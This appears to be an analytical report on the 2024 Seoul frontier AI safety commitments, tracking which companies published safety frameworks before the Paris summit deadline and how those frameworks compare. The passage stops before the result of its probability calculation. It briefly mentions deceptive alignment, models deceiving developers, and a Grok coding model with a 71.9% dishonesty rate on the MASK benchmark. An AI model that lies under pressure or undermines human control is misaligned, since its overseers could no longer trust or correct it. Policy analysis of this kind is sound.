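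- **Thresholds:** It sets out the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It explains how it chose its thresholds, gives specific examples, and takes input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate.
- **Safeguards:** It explains how it will identify and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds.
- **Halting:** It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

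Signatories also agreed to assign responsibility and resources for this work inside their companies, and to explain what part outsiders play in checking it. They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justifies.

The commitments apply only to frontier models, so a smaller developer could argue that a framework would not apply to any of its models. The text does not specify who would decide whether that is true.

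Much of what the pledge called for was already in writing. The UK government had recommended the same approach in October 2023. METR found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already contained the main elements, from risk assessment to halting. In a statement on the day of the pledge, OpenAI (2024) described the commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken" and gave its Preparedness Framework as an example of what companies had promised to publish. OpenAI marked the summit by listing ten safety practices it already had.

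But the pledge went further than Google's framework, which had been published four days earlier and did not use the word "commit". In Seoul, Google committed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risks below its thresholds. It also agreed to explain how its safeguards would do this, which it had put off in the framework. Google had met the publication deadline before signing, but the framework's contents still needed work, and it published a revision in February 2025.

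The pledge could make the most difference at the other thirteen companies, which did not yet have frameworks. Four of them (Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft) had received the British request in 2023 and answered it without producing a framework. The pledge added a public promise and a deadline for them to meet. What they published by February 2025 is a better test of the pledge than anything from the three companies that already had frameworks, but it is an imperfect test, because by then they could also copy or compete with those three frameworks.

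### No penalty for missing the deadline

The text sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise and names no body to check whether the frameworks are adequate. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's summary from two days later, notes that some observers had criticised the commitments for being voluntary. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

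Some supporters saw the pledge as a step towards regulation. In the UK government's press release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed it but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said it helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". A company that expected such laws had another reason to write a framework, so it is harder to credit the pledge alone for what companies published afterwards.

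A signatory that missed the deadline did risk public embarrassment. Anyone could check on the first day of the Paris summit whether it had published a framework, whereas judging the quality of its thresholds takes expertise and time. The deadline therefore gave companies more incentive to publish a framework than to make it good. Some were evidently willing to risk the embarrassment. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, said in the same press release that the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France, but Inflection is one of the six signatories that METR later named as having published nothing.

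### When the Paris date became known

The Seoul commitments tied the deadline to the French summit but gave no date for it. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the text that governments adopted at the same meeting, also mentions the summit without a date. But the UK government said in its 21 May press release that the summit would take place in early 2025, and Freshfields repeated this on 23 May.

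The summit's month was public by September, when *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gave it as February 2025. The exact days were known by 26 November, when they appeared in the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a note passing on information from France to the other member states. The French organisers may have announced both the month and the days earlier.

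There is no sign in these documents that the summit's date moved after the companies signed, and a November date would have contradicted what the British government said on the day of the pledge. A postponement would have been a useful test of the deadline's effect. If France had moved the summit from November 2024 to February, companies working to the deadline would have waited until February to publish, while those on their own schedules would still have published in the autumn.

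The signatories therefore knew from the start that they had until early 2025, between seven and ten months. Because the deadline didn't change, we can't tell whether a company that published in February 2025 was working to it or simply needed nine months to write its framework.

According to Freshfields, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative also agreed in Seoul to develop proposals on shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. The companies had promised to take input from their home governments, where appropriate, on their own thresholds. A cautious company therefore had a defensible reason to wait until close to the deadline, in case officials produced something it would have to use.

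### NAVER and Magic published early

NAVER, the South Korean internet company, published its framework on 17 June 2024, 27 days after signing the commitments and almost eight months before the deadline. The company announced it in a press release that day, and NAVER (2024) gives the same "Initial Publication Date" on its cover. NAVER (2024) posted the English version on the company's technology blog on 7 August, so anyone who finds only that version might date the framework 51 days too late.

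NAVER addresses loss of control over AI systems and their misuse, for instance to make biochemical weapons. For misuse, it sorts systems by whether they serve a general or a special purpose and by whether their need for safety guardrails is low or high. If the need is high, NAVER withholds a general-purpose system until it has taken additional safety measures, and does not deploy a special-purpose system at all. It doesn't define how much risk makes the need "high", so an outsider could not check whether NAVER had sorted a system correctly.

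NAVER does not mention the Seoul summit, the commitments or the deadline in its press release or the framework. It presents the framework as the next step after its 2021 ethics principles and the ethics consultation process it set up in 2022. But it had just signed the commitments at a summit that its own government co-hosted, and this very likely influenced when it published the framework.

The text of NAVER's framework suggests that Google DeepMind's example also influenced it. NAVER reassesses its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased six-fold, and says that the computing power used in training can serve as an indicator of performance. Google DeepMind had announced nearly the same two triggers on 17 May. If NAVER took them from Google DeepMind's document, it settled that part of its framework within a month, though it may have started drafting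 the rest earlier. Having a rival's example to follow possibly helped NAVER to publish so soon.

In a later version of its framework, NAVER calls the first version, from 2024, "Beta". That label is not used here because it is not in the original title.

Magic, a Californian company that wants to build artificial general intelligence by automating research and code, published its AGI Readiness Policy in July 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. METR summarised the policy as a commitment not to deploy frontier coding models without first evaluating them for dangerous capabilities.

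Magic had not signed the Seoul commitments at that point. AGORA's copy, collected that September, at least seven weeks after Magic published its policy, does not list the company. On 7 February 2025, officials added Magic, NVIDIA, MiniMax and 01.AI to the British government's list, and MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported that day that the four had joined. Magic might have agreed somewhat earlier than the list shows.

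Magic published its policy without having promised to, and it was not among the companies that answered the British request in 2023 either. The policy is good evidence that a company could adopt a framework without a pledge, but weaker evidence that the summits had no influence on Magic. By July, three leading developers had frameworks and thirteen more companies had promised one. A start-up that claimed to be building artificial general intelligence might well have wanted to look as responsible as they did.

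Counts from the time differ on whether these two documents were frameworks. *A Grading Rubric*, from September 2024, counts four companies with frameworks, including Magic but not NAVER. In November, METR counted three and put Magic in a footnote as "another relevant policy". By March 2025, METR included both Magic and NAVER. METR's later count places two companies' first frameworks between the Seoul summit and November 2024, where its earlier count had none, which makes publication look less concentrated around the Paris summit.

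### Anthropic's revision of October 2024

Anthropic published a major revision of its policy on 15 October 2024, almost five months after the Seoul summit and four months before the Paris summit. Anthropic didn't need a new document to meet the deadline. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) attributes the changes to a year of experience with the first version and mentions neither summit.

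The details support that explanation. Anthropic had reviewed how well it followed its own policy and found a small number of lapses, such as completing a set of evaluations three days late. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better process for tracking compliance. It also rewrote the thresholds. One now covers models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other covers models that could independently carry out complex AI research.

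The first anniversary of Anthropic's policy is a simpler explanation for its autumn revision than the Seoul commitments, though there are two faint links to Seoul. Anthropic had shared its assessment methodology with "both AI Safety Institutes", and the commitments encouraged companies to consult governments. Anthropic also hoped its experience would help other companies write their own policies, as thirteen signatories had promised in May to do, but it had expressed a similar hope in September 2023, long before any company had a deadline.

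## February 2025: what companies published before the Paris summit

At the start of February 2025, five companies had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NAVER and Magic. By 12 February, the day after the Paris summit closed, six more had published one: Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere. All six had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Google DeepMind also revised its framework in the week before the summit.

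The table shows the timing of each publication relative to the Paris deadline of 10 February. The last column shows whether the company mentions the Seoul commitments or the Paris summit in the document or its announcement.

| Company | Document | Made public in February 2025 | Days from the deadline | Type | Seoul or Paris named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Probably 3–6 February | 7 to 4 before | First publication | Seoul |
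| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, second version | 4 February | 6 before | Revision | Seoul |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February | 4 before | First publication | Seoul |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By 12 February, probably 6–10 February | Probably 4 to 0 before | First publication | Seoul |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Probably 9 or 10 February | 1 before or 0 | First publication | Seoul |
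| xAI | Risk Management Framework (Draft) | 10 February, from the file name | 0 | First publication, draft | Neither |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | By 11 February, possibly earlier | 1 after at the latest | First publication | Seoul |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (Draft), second text | 20 February, from the file name | 10 after | Revision, draft | Neither |

The table omits OpenAI's progress report of 7 February, which was not a framework, and the papers from IBM and Samsung, which METR does not count.

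### How firm the dates are

Google DeepMind and G42 have the best-documented dates. Google DeepMind dated its announcement 4 February, and Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) appeared the same morning. G42 (2025) issued a press release at 10:00 GMT on 6 February, and The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) came out that day. The web address METR recorded for G42's PDF is consistent with that date. It contains the digits 9517/3882/2182, which, without the slashes and the first two digits, look like a Unix timestamp (the number of seconds since 1970, which many web systems use to label files). That timestamp would be 06:09 GMT on 6 February, just under four hours before the press release.

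Meta's announcement gives only the month of publication. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, wrote that Meta's framework and Google DeepMind's revised one were coming out in the same week, which began on Monday 3 February.

METR's early-2025 list of frameworks appears to be in order of publication, which helps narrow the range of possible dates. All the entries with known dates fit this order if METR dated NAVER's framework by its English version of August 2024 rather than the Korean original of June. The six newcomers appear in the order Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI. If the order is chronological, Meta published no later than 6 February, and Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published between 6 and 10 February. The table marks those dates as probable or possible because they are inferred from the order alone.

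The only date in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is the label "Version 1 (February 2025)". A copy saved on 12 February, the day after the summit, proves that it was public by then. We can rule out that Microsoft published it that day only because of the order of METR's list.

Amazon's file name is a better clue. It ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which in the American style would mean 7 and 9 February. Someone at Amazon apparently called the text final on the Friday before the summit, then saved another version on the Sunday. That file can't have been online before 9 February, although it may have replaced a slightly earlier one.

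Cohere (2025) dated its announcement 11 February, the second day of the summit according to the joint statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). If the framework came out that day, it was a day late by the rule used here, though on time under the most lenient reading of the pledge. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, also puts the deadline at 10 February. But Cohere wrote that it "has published" the framework, so the PDF may have gone online before the announcement, as the order of METR's list suggests. An archived copy from 10 February or earlier would confirm that Cohere met the deadline.

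xAI put no date on its draft, and the date in the table comes from the file name, which begins "2025.02.10". Its second draft has the same kind of name, with 20 February as the date. The second text is almost identical to the first and still describes itself as the "first draft iteration", so anyone who found only that file would conclude that xAI had missed the deadline by ten days. The one change of substance is an exception that lets Grok answer dangerous requests if the information is already easy to find, for example through an internet search.

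xAI's deadline for updating the draft gives some further support for 10 February. In the draft, xAI promised an updated version within three months, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, gave the deadline as 10 May. He took this date from the Midas Project, which may have worked it out from the same file name, so the support isn't fully independent. Çelebi also wrote that xAI released the draft at the "AI Seoul Summit in February", confusing Seoul with Paris.

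### How directly the companies cited the pledge

Five of the six newcomers referred to the Seoul commitments, in widely varying terms. Microsoft stated the strongest link, writing that its framework "has its genesis in" the commitments. A company that wanted credit for acting on its own initiative would have had reason to leave out this statement about cause.

Microsoft's earlier conduct makes the statement more believable. It had not disclosed its capability thresholds when it answered the British request in October 2023. The 2025 framework contains thresholds and a two-stage process for applying them. Microsoft first uses general benchmarks to test skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering in any model that it expects may be at the frontier, or whose initial training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A model with frontier capabilities then gets a deeper assessment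 in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Microsoft rates the risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical. It deploys a model only if safeguards bring every rating down to medium or below, and it promises to pause development if they can't.

Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) says in its first sentence that the company is sharing its framework "in line with the commitment" it made at Seoul, and the framework itself opens with nearly the same words. Meta thus ties publication to the pledge without claiming that the idea came from it.

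Meta's framework starts from the catastrophes the company wants to prevent, in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. For each one, Meta describes how an attacker might cause it, then asks how much a model would help. If a model would uniquely enable one of these scenarios and Meta can't reduce the risk, it promises to stop development. Much of the announcement, however, argues that releasing models openly is "not optional" and is essential to American leadership in technology. Meta evidently saw the publication as a chance to defend its business strategy as well as to keep a promise.

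Amazon describes its framework as "consistent with" its endorsement of what it calls the Korea Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A company could write that about a document it had planned anyway, so this wording is weaker evidence than Microsoft's that the commitments prompted the framework. Amazon sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and commits not to deploy a model that crosses one without adequate safeguards. For example, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it lets a moderately skilled attacker discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.

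Amazon kept only part of the Seoul promise to halt both development and deployment in the extreme case. In its comparison of frameworks, METR credits Amazon with setting conditions for halting deployment but not for halting development.

G42 announced its framework as "reinforcing its commitment" to both the Seoul commitments and the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration was an agreement between governments and did not oblige G42 to publish anything. But G42 listed its signing of the Seoul commitments first among the highlights of its press release, and The National described the framework as the culmination of that pledge. G42 also says in the press release that it has thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and autonomous decision-making, but METR found only the first two in the framework's initial list.

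Cohere made the loosest connection. Its announcement calls the framework part of "several industry commitments", including those from Seoul, but the framework itself does not mention the summit.

Cohere also rejected much of what it had signed up to. Cohere (2025) argues that the research behind setting thresholds for catastrophic risks is immature. It says that studies of whether language models help people make biological weapons look mainly at access to information and don't compare the models systematically with an internet search. Cohere says it will concentrate on risks it can measure or observe today, such as insecure code and discriminatory summaries of job applications. It considers a new model acceptable if tests show no significant decline from the previous one. This rule limits how much worse a model can be than its predecessor, but it doesn't set a level of danger at which Cohere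 would stop.

Given these doubts, Cohere had little reason of its own to write something called a "frontier model framework", which suggests that the pledge mattered to the company despite the casual reference to it. But most of the text describes security practices that Cohere promotes to banks and governments as an advantage of its products, so it might have published a similar paper for its customers anyway, under another title.

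A company's citation of its Seoul pledge is better evidence that the deadline influenced its timing than the publication date alone. A company might publish in early February by coincidence, but if it says it is keeping a promise due that week, the deadline is a natural explanation for the date. Companies sometimes link their work to a government initiative after the fact, as OpenAI did with its White House promises in December 2023. The February 2025 citations are more credible because the Seoul commitments called for a framework, while the White House promises did not.

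### Help from earlier frameworks

By this time companies could also copy from one another. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" are close in name and purpose to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" of May 2024. Microsoft has the same four risk ratings that OpenAI used in 2023, and the same rule that a model may be released only if it scores medium or below with safeguards. This resemblance is unsurprising, since Microsoft had worked closely with OpenAI on reviewing models.

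Some companies also had outside help. G42 said that METR and SaferAI, another organisation that works on AI risk, had supported the development of its framework. Amazon thanked METR for its feedback, and Cohere thanked researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

These models and advisers made a framework easier to write, and may have made a company without one look negligent. But they don't explain the dates well. OpenAI's ratings had been public since December 2023 and Google DeepMind's capability levels since May 2024, so Microsoft and Amazon could have adopted them months earlier. The deadline better explains why both did so in about the same week.

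### xAI's unfinished draft

xAI is the only newcomer that named neither Seoul nor Paris. Even so, its draft is among the clearer signs that the deadline influenced when companies published.

xAI's draft has a table of tests with a threshold for each, but the thresholds are placeholders, written as "X%" followed by an example. The example for a test of practical virology is 15%. xAI notes that expert virologists average 22.1% in their own specialities, and that the best language models scored 35.4% in January 2025. The example is lower than both because the thresholds are meant to test Grok's safeguards. xAI considers the safeguards adequate only if Grok stays within the thresholds, so a low score would show that they were keeping Grok from giving dangerous answers. xAI said it would choose the real tests and numbers in a future version. It also admitted that its plans for loss of control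 were "not yet fully developed".

xAI's draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it did not restrict any model that xAI had released or was working on.

xAI probably published this text on 10 February, the opening day of the summit, because of the promise it had made in Seoul, although the company never said so. It also invited researchers to suggest better tests, which gave it a good reason to publish early, but it could have asked for comments in January or March.

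xAI missed its own deadline of 10 May, as Çelebi reported, and dated its full framework 20 August, 102 days later (xAI, 2025). Yet it had a draft ready, however rough, for the Paris deadline, which it shared with fifteen other companies and which fell on the first day of an international summit. One company's record is weak evidence, and finishing a framework is harder than drafting one, but we would expect this contrast if public attention was part of why the Paris deadline worked.

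### Google DeepMind's revision

Google DeepMind had met the deadline before it signed the pledge, so it didn't need to publish anything for the Paris summit. But it had not yet matched safeguards to its capability thresholds.

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes the company's revised framework, which now recommends a level of security for each threshold, with especially high levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, the company develops safeguards and writes a "safety case", an argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. A governance body inside the company must approve the safety case before the model's general release. The revision also addresses "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control, for the first time.

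Google DeepMind attributed the update to its work with experts since the first framework and to its experience applying that framework to models such as Gemini 2.0. That explanation fits its May 2024 plan to have the framework fully working by early 2025. The company mentioned the Seoul commitments only in the conclusion, as "an important step" towards common standards, and did not mention Paris.

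Semafor noted that the company had announced the revision "ahead of an international AI summit in Paris next week", without saying that the summit caused it. The two executives Semafor interviewed gave technical reasons. Tom Lue, the head of governance, said safety tests had to change to account for models that become more capable by doing more computing when they answer a question, and for AI agents that carry out tasks for their users.

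Those developments explain why Google DeepMind wanted a revision, but not why it published one in February rather than January or March. It had also published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit, and Lue himself had linked that framework to the summit. Both publications came in the week before a summit, which suggests that the company habitually used these events to attract attention. It didn't time every version this way, because it had a version 3.0 by December 2025, and there was no summit in the series between Paris and New Delhi in February 2026.

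The pledge did not require Google DeepMind to publish the revision by that date, so the summit was at most an occasion for publishing it. Meta or Amazon, however, would have broken a promise by waiting until March.

### OpenAI's progress report

OpenAI didn't need a new framework for Paris either. On 7 February, three days before the deadline, it published a seven-page progress report instead.

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* opens with the words "Ahead of the Paris AI Action Summit" and is presented as an account of progress on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. None of the companies in the table named the summit as the occasion for publishing when they announced their frameworks. OpenAI's update would be the clearest case of the week if the only test were whether a document owed its timing to the summit.

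But in the report, OpenAI restated the rules of its 2023 beta framework rather than introducing a new one. It said it was "actively working on" a revised version with refined thresholds and safeguards, which it planned to publish later in the year. By December 2025, METR listed the framework as version 2.

The report did contain some newer information about oversight. OpenAI's board had formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with the power to delay a release. Government testers in the United States and Britain had evaluated OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 models under the company's August 2024 agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. Other passages, such as those on a clean-energy hackathon and a phone number for reaching ChatGPT, had little to do with severe risks.

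OpenAI was revising its framework as the summit approached but did not publish the revision in time. The pledge gave it no reason to hurry, since the beta version of its framework already met the requirement to publish, though the summit did give it a reason to have something to show. Similarly, before the Bletchley summit, five companies without a framework responded to the British government by describing their existing practices.

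Counting OpenAI's report as a framework would overstate the deadline's effect, but the lack of a new framework doesn't count against the pledge.

### How observers judged the documents

Johnston described Meta's framework and Google DeepMind's revision as an "implicit fulfillment" of the Seoul commitments. The word "implicit" is fair for Google DeepMind, which praised the commitments without presenting its revision as a response to them, but Meta had explicitly presented its framework as a response.

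Johnston's main point was that both companies had attached conditions that could excuse them from their promises. Meta promised to restrict access to its most dangerous models and protect them from hacking only as far as this was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that society gains much less if one company protects its models and its rivals don't. But a rival could make the same argument, and then each company would be waiting for the others. Johnston asked whether a document with such conditions fulfilled a commitment.

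Observers disagreed about whether Meta had kept its promise. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* commended the company for fulfilling its commitments, but criticised it for considering only misuse by people and for leaving unclear when a model "uniquely" enables an attack. On 19 February, The Midas Project (2025) named Meta and xAI among the majority of the original signatories that had failed to keep every part of the promise. Both companies had published by the deadline, if xAI's draft counts, so the dispute was largely about content. The Center for AI Policy gave Meta credit for publishing a framework, while The Midas Project judged it against everything the pledge said a framework should contain.

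On the first day of the summit, Johnston released a report card on the companies' policies and called both compliance and quality "much worse than I would have hoped". He also doubted that companies were in a "race to the top" on safety to win talent and public trust. He saw little urgency or rigour in the documents, and thought they differed mostly in how vague they were. Cohere's lack of thresholds and xAI's placeholders support his view, but Microsoft's detailed ratings and Google DeepMind's new safety cases fit it less well. A half-finished draft published on the day of the deadline makes more sense as the work of a company that needed to publish something than of one competing mainly on quality.

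## Signatories that published late or not at all

When the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, nine of the twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments had no framework. Two of them, IBM and Samsung, offered documents that month that did not amount to frameworks, and the other seven had published nothing. By December 2025, only NVIDIA among the nine had published a framework.

The table groups the signatories by what they had published at three points in time. A dash means the December 2025 entry is the latest known status.

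| Signatories | 10 February 2025 | December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Framework | Framework | Updated framework |
| Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NAVER | Framework | Framework | – |
| Cohere | Framework, possibly a day late | Framework | – |
| xAI | Draft | Framework | Updated framework |
| NVIDIA | Nothing | Framework | – |
| IBM, Samsung | Partial document (Samsung's exact date unknown) | Partial document | – |
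| Mistral AI | Nothing | Nothing | No full framework by June |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing by June |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | Nothing | Nothing | – |

The first two columns rely mainly on two versions of METR's list. The earlier version dates from about March 2025, since it includes the February frameworks but still labels OpenAI's document a beta. It lists eleven frameworks and seven signatories without one. The December version lists twelve frameworks. Only NVIDIA has changed groups, moving to the companies that published.

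The share of signatories that missed the deadline depends on whether we count the four companies that joined late. Of those four, Magic already had a framework, but NVIDIA, MiniMax and 01.AI may have had only days to write one. Among the original sixteen, six (38%) had no framework at the deadline. Of those six, Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing at all, although they had known about the deadline for almost nine months.

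None of these six original signatories had published a framework by December 2025 either. If they had only needed more time, at least one would probably have finished in the ten months after the summit.

### The companies that published nothing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes Mistral and Zhipu among the nine leading AI companies it grades, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Neither could easily claim that it was too small for the Seoul commitments to apply.

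The index states that Zhipu has no published framework. It advises Mistral to publish "a full safety framework" but doesn't specify whether the company has published part of one. Mistral received an F for safety frameworks and had the lowest overall score of the nine companies. The index describes Mistral's leaders as consistently downplaying the risks of frontier AI. If so, Mistral may never have been keen to write a framework, though it had pledged to and the deadline fell at a summit in its home country.

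Chinese regulation is one possible reason Zhipu broke its promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) noted that self-governance is much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and that China already regulates advanced AI. A company that answers to a regulator may see little use in writing its own rules. But Zhipu had the same regulator when it signed the pledge, so regulation is not a full explanation.

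The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out in January that a set of Chinese safety commitments closely resembled the Seoul ones. It suggested that the two might converge further if more Chinese companies signed up at the upcoming Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI did sign, but none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December.

Location alone doesn't explain which signatories published. The Technology Innovation Institute is based in Abu Dhabi, as is G42, which published on time. Inflection is American, like most of the companies that kept the pledge. It had also answered the British request for safety policies in 2023.

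### IBM's and Samsung's partial documents

IBM and Samsung did respond to the deadline, but neither company's paper set a threshold for severe risk, which the pledge required.

Samsung could have kept the pledge with fairly little effort by setting a threshold and explaining why its models were far below it. Its paper covers AI on consumer devices, and the company might reasonably say that a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. METR described the two companies' documents in the same words in December as in the spring, which suggests that neither had published anything more complete by then.

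These documents show that a deadline can prompt a company to publish something other than what it promised. Thirteen signatories had published some kind of document by the end of February, but only eleven had published a framework.

### The Midas Project's tracker

Tyler Johnston released the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a report card on the sixteen original signatories, on the first day of the summit. The Midas Project, which announced the results on 19 February, found that ten of the sixteen had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the pledge. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

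The tracker graded the content of the policies as well as whether they existed, and considered their implementation where there was evidence, so its figure of ten is not a count of companies that missed the deadline. By METR's criterion, only six of the sixteen had no framework. If The Midas Project also rejected the IBM and Samsung papers, the other four of the ten had published something that it considered inadequate. Those four include Meta and xAI, since the announcement names both.

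There were six F grades and six original signatories without a framework, so an F may simply have meant that a company had not published one. But the announcement does not list the companies that received an F, and xAI's draft, which had placeholder thresholds, could have received one too.

The Midas Project also criticised companies that had published on time. It found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited many policies with addressing serious risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

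Johnston called the grades "one opinionated take", but a later assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reached similar conclusions. It scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria and also ranked Anthropic first, with only 34%. Cohere came last with 8%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and are stricter than what the companies promised in Seoul, so a low score suggests a weak framework but doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its pledge.

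METR's lists are more useful for measuring the effect of the deadline, because they separate whether a company published from how good its framework was. The tracker is the better guide to whether companies kept their promises.

### NVIDIA's late addition

NVIDIA's Frontier AI Risk Assessment is the only framework METR added between its spring and December lists. Its exact publication date is uncertain, and METR may have taken some time to notice it.

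According to METR's comparison of frameworks, NVIDIA's framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination. NVIDIA sorts its models into risk categories by capability, intended use and autonomy. METR found five of the nine elements it looks for in the framework, including a condition for halting development. NVIDIA doesn't set capability thresholds or a condition for halting deployment.

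NVIDIA's document therefore doesn't meet the strict definition of a framework, which requires thresholds. The nine companies that met that definition in December 2025 had all published a first version by the Paris deadline, with the possible exception of xAI, whose thresholds were only placeholders until August.

On either definition, new frameworks nearly stopped after the deadline. Six companies published their first framework in the ten days up to 12 February, and METR added only one more in the rest of the year. Part of the reason is that only nine signatories still lacked a framework, and some of them had already shown little interest in writing one. All twelve companies with frameworks in December were signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, Chinese developers that had not signed, still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

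Companies that already had frameworks kept revising them. METR lists new versions of Anthropic's policy in March and May 2025, and OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind also revised theirs that year.

### xAI replaces its placeholders

xAI's full framework, dated 20 August 2025, came more than three months after the date xAI had set for itself and 191 days after the Paris deadline. Gallagher uses the Paris deadline and calls the framework six months late, which treats the February draft as too incomplete to count. By the rule used here, xAI's first publication was on time and its revision was late.

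xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) replaced the placeholders with two numerical limits. The first concerns questions about biology and chemistry that Grok is supposed to refuse. xAI will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of them on an internal test, which xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The second limit is a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers when it is under pressure to lie.

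xAI set no limit for cyberattacks. It wrote that outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic attacks, so it would rely for the time being on training Grok to refuse clearly criminal requests. It planned to add more thresholds later.

A week after publishing these limits, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded one of them. Gallagher reports that the model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with such models, since they can act on their own. The framework states the threshold without exempting coding models, so her criticism seems fair. But outsiders could catch the problem only because xAI had published a number, which many companies with vaguer frameworks have avoided doing.

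xAI has since issued two further versions. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, was written to comply with California's law, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, about two months after telling governments that a revision was on the way.

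OpenAI simplified its framework in version 2, which has High and Critical thresholds but drops the beta's low and medium ratings. It also changed the risk categories, and METR lists the new ones as biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. They no longer include persuasion, which the beta covered.

The Longterm Wiki says that OpenAI also removed a provision in April without mentioning it in the list of changes. A wiki is a weak source, but such an omission would matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that outsiders struggle to tell a sensible adjustment from a weaker commitment when a company doesn't record and justify its changes.

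### No visible response from governments

No government appears to have publicly responded to the missed pledges. The UK government last updated its page on the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, to add the four late signatories, three of which had no framework. The British technology ministry did not reply when MLex asked it for comment that day.

The government had no penalty to impose, but it could have published a list of which companies had delivered. It had done something similar in October 2023, when it published a table of the companies' answers to its request. After the Paris deadline, METR and The Midas Project published such lists instead. The Midas Project argued that governments shared responsibility for making sure companies didn't improve their reputations with safety promises they didn't keep. Officials may have contacted companies privately, but a signatory that published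 nothing faced no public consequence from the governments that had announced its pledge.

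## How strong the Paris cluster is

Eight companies published their first framework between the Seoul pledge and the Paris deadline, six of them in the last two weeks. If each company had picked its date independently and at random, the chance of at least six falling in those two weeks would be about 1 in 1.8 million. That overstates the evidence for clustering, because the six had signed the same pledge and could watch one another. Under more realistic assumptions, the chance is between 1 in 64 and 1 in 9,300, which is still low enough to reject the idea that the dates were spread evenly.

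These figures don't come from published research. They follow from the publication dates in the earlier sections.

### The calculation

The companies made the Seoul pledge on 21 May 2024, 265 days before the Paris deadline. If each framework were equally likely to appear on any of those days, it would have a 5.3% chance of appearing in the last 14, from 28 January to 10 February 2025. We would then expect 0.4 of the eight frameworks to appear in those two weeks.

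NAVER published in June 2024 and Magic in July, both well outside the fortnight. The other six are Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Google DeepMind's revision of 4 February doesn't count, because the company already had a framework. NVIDIA doesn't count either, because after the summit METR still listed it as having published nothing.

The binomial formula gives the chance that at least k of n independent publications fall in a window, if each has probability p of doing so:

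P(X ≥ k) = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i publications out of n. With n = 8, k = 6 and p = 14/265, this becomes:

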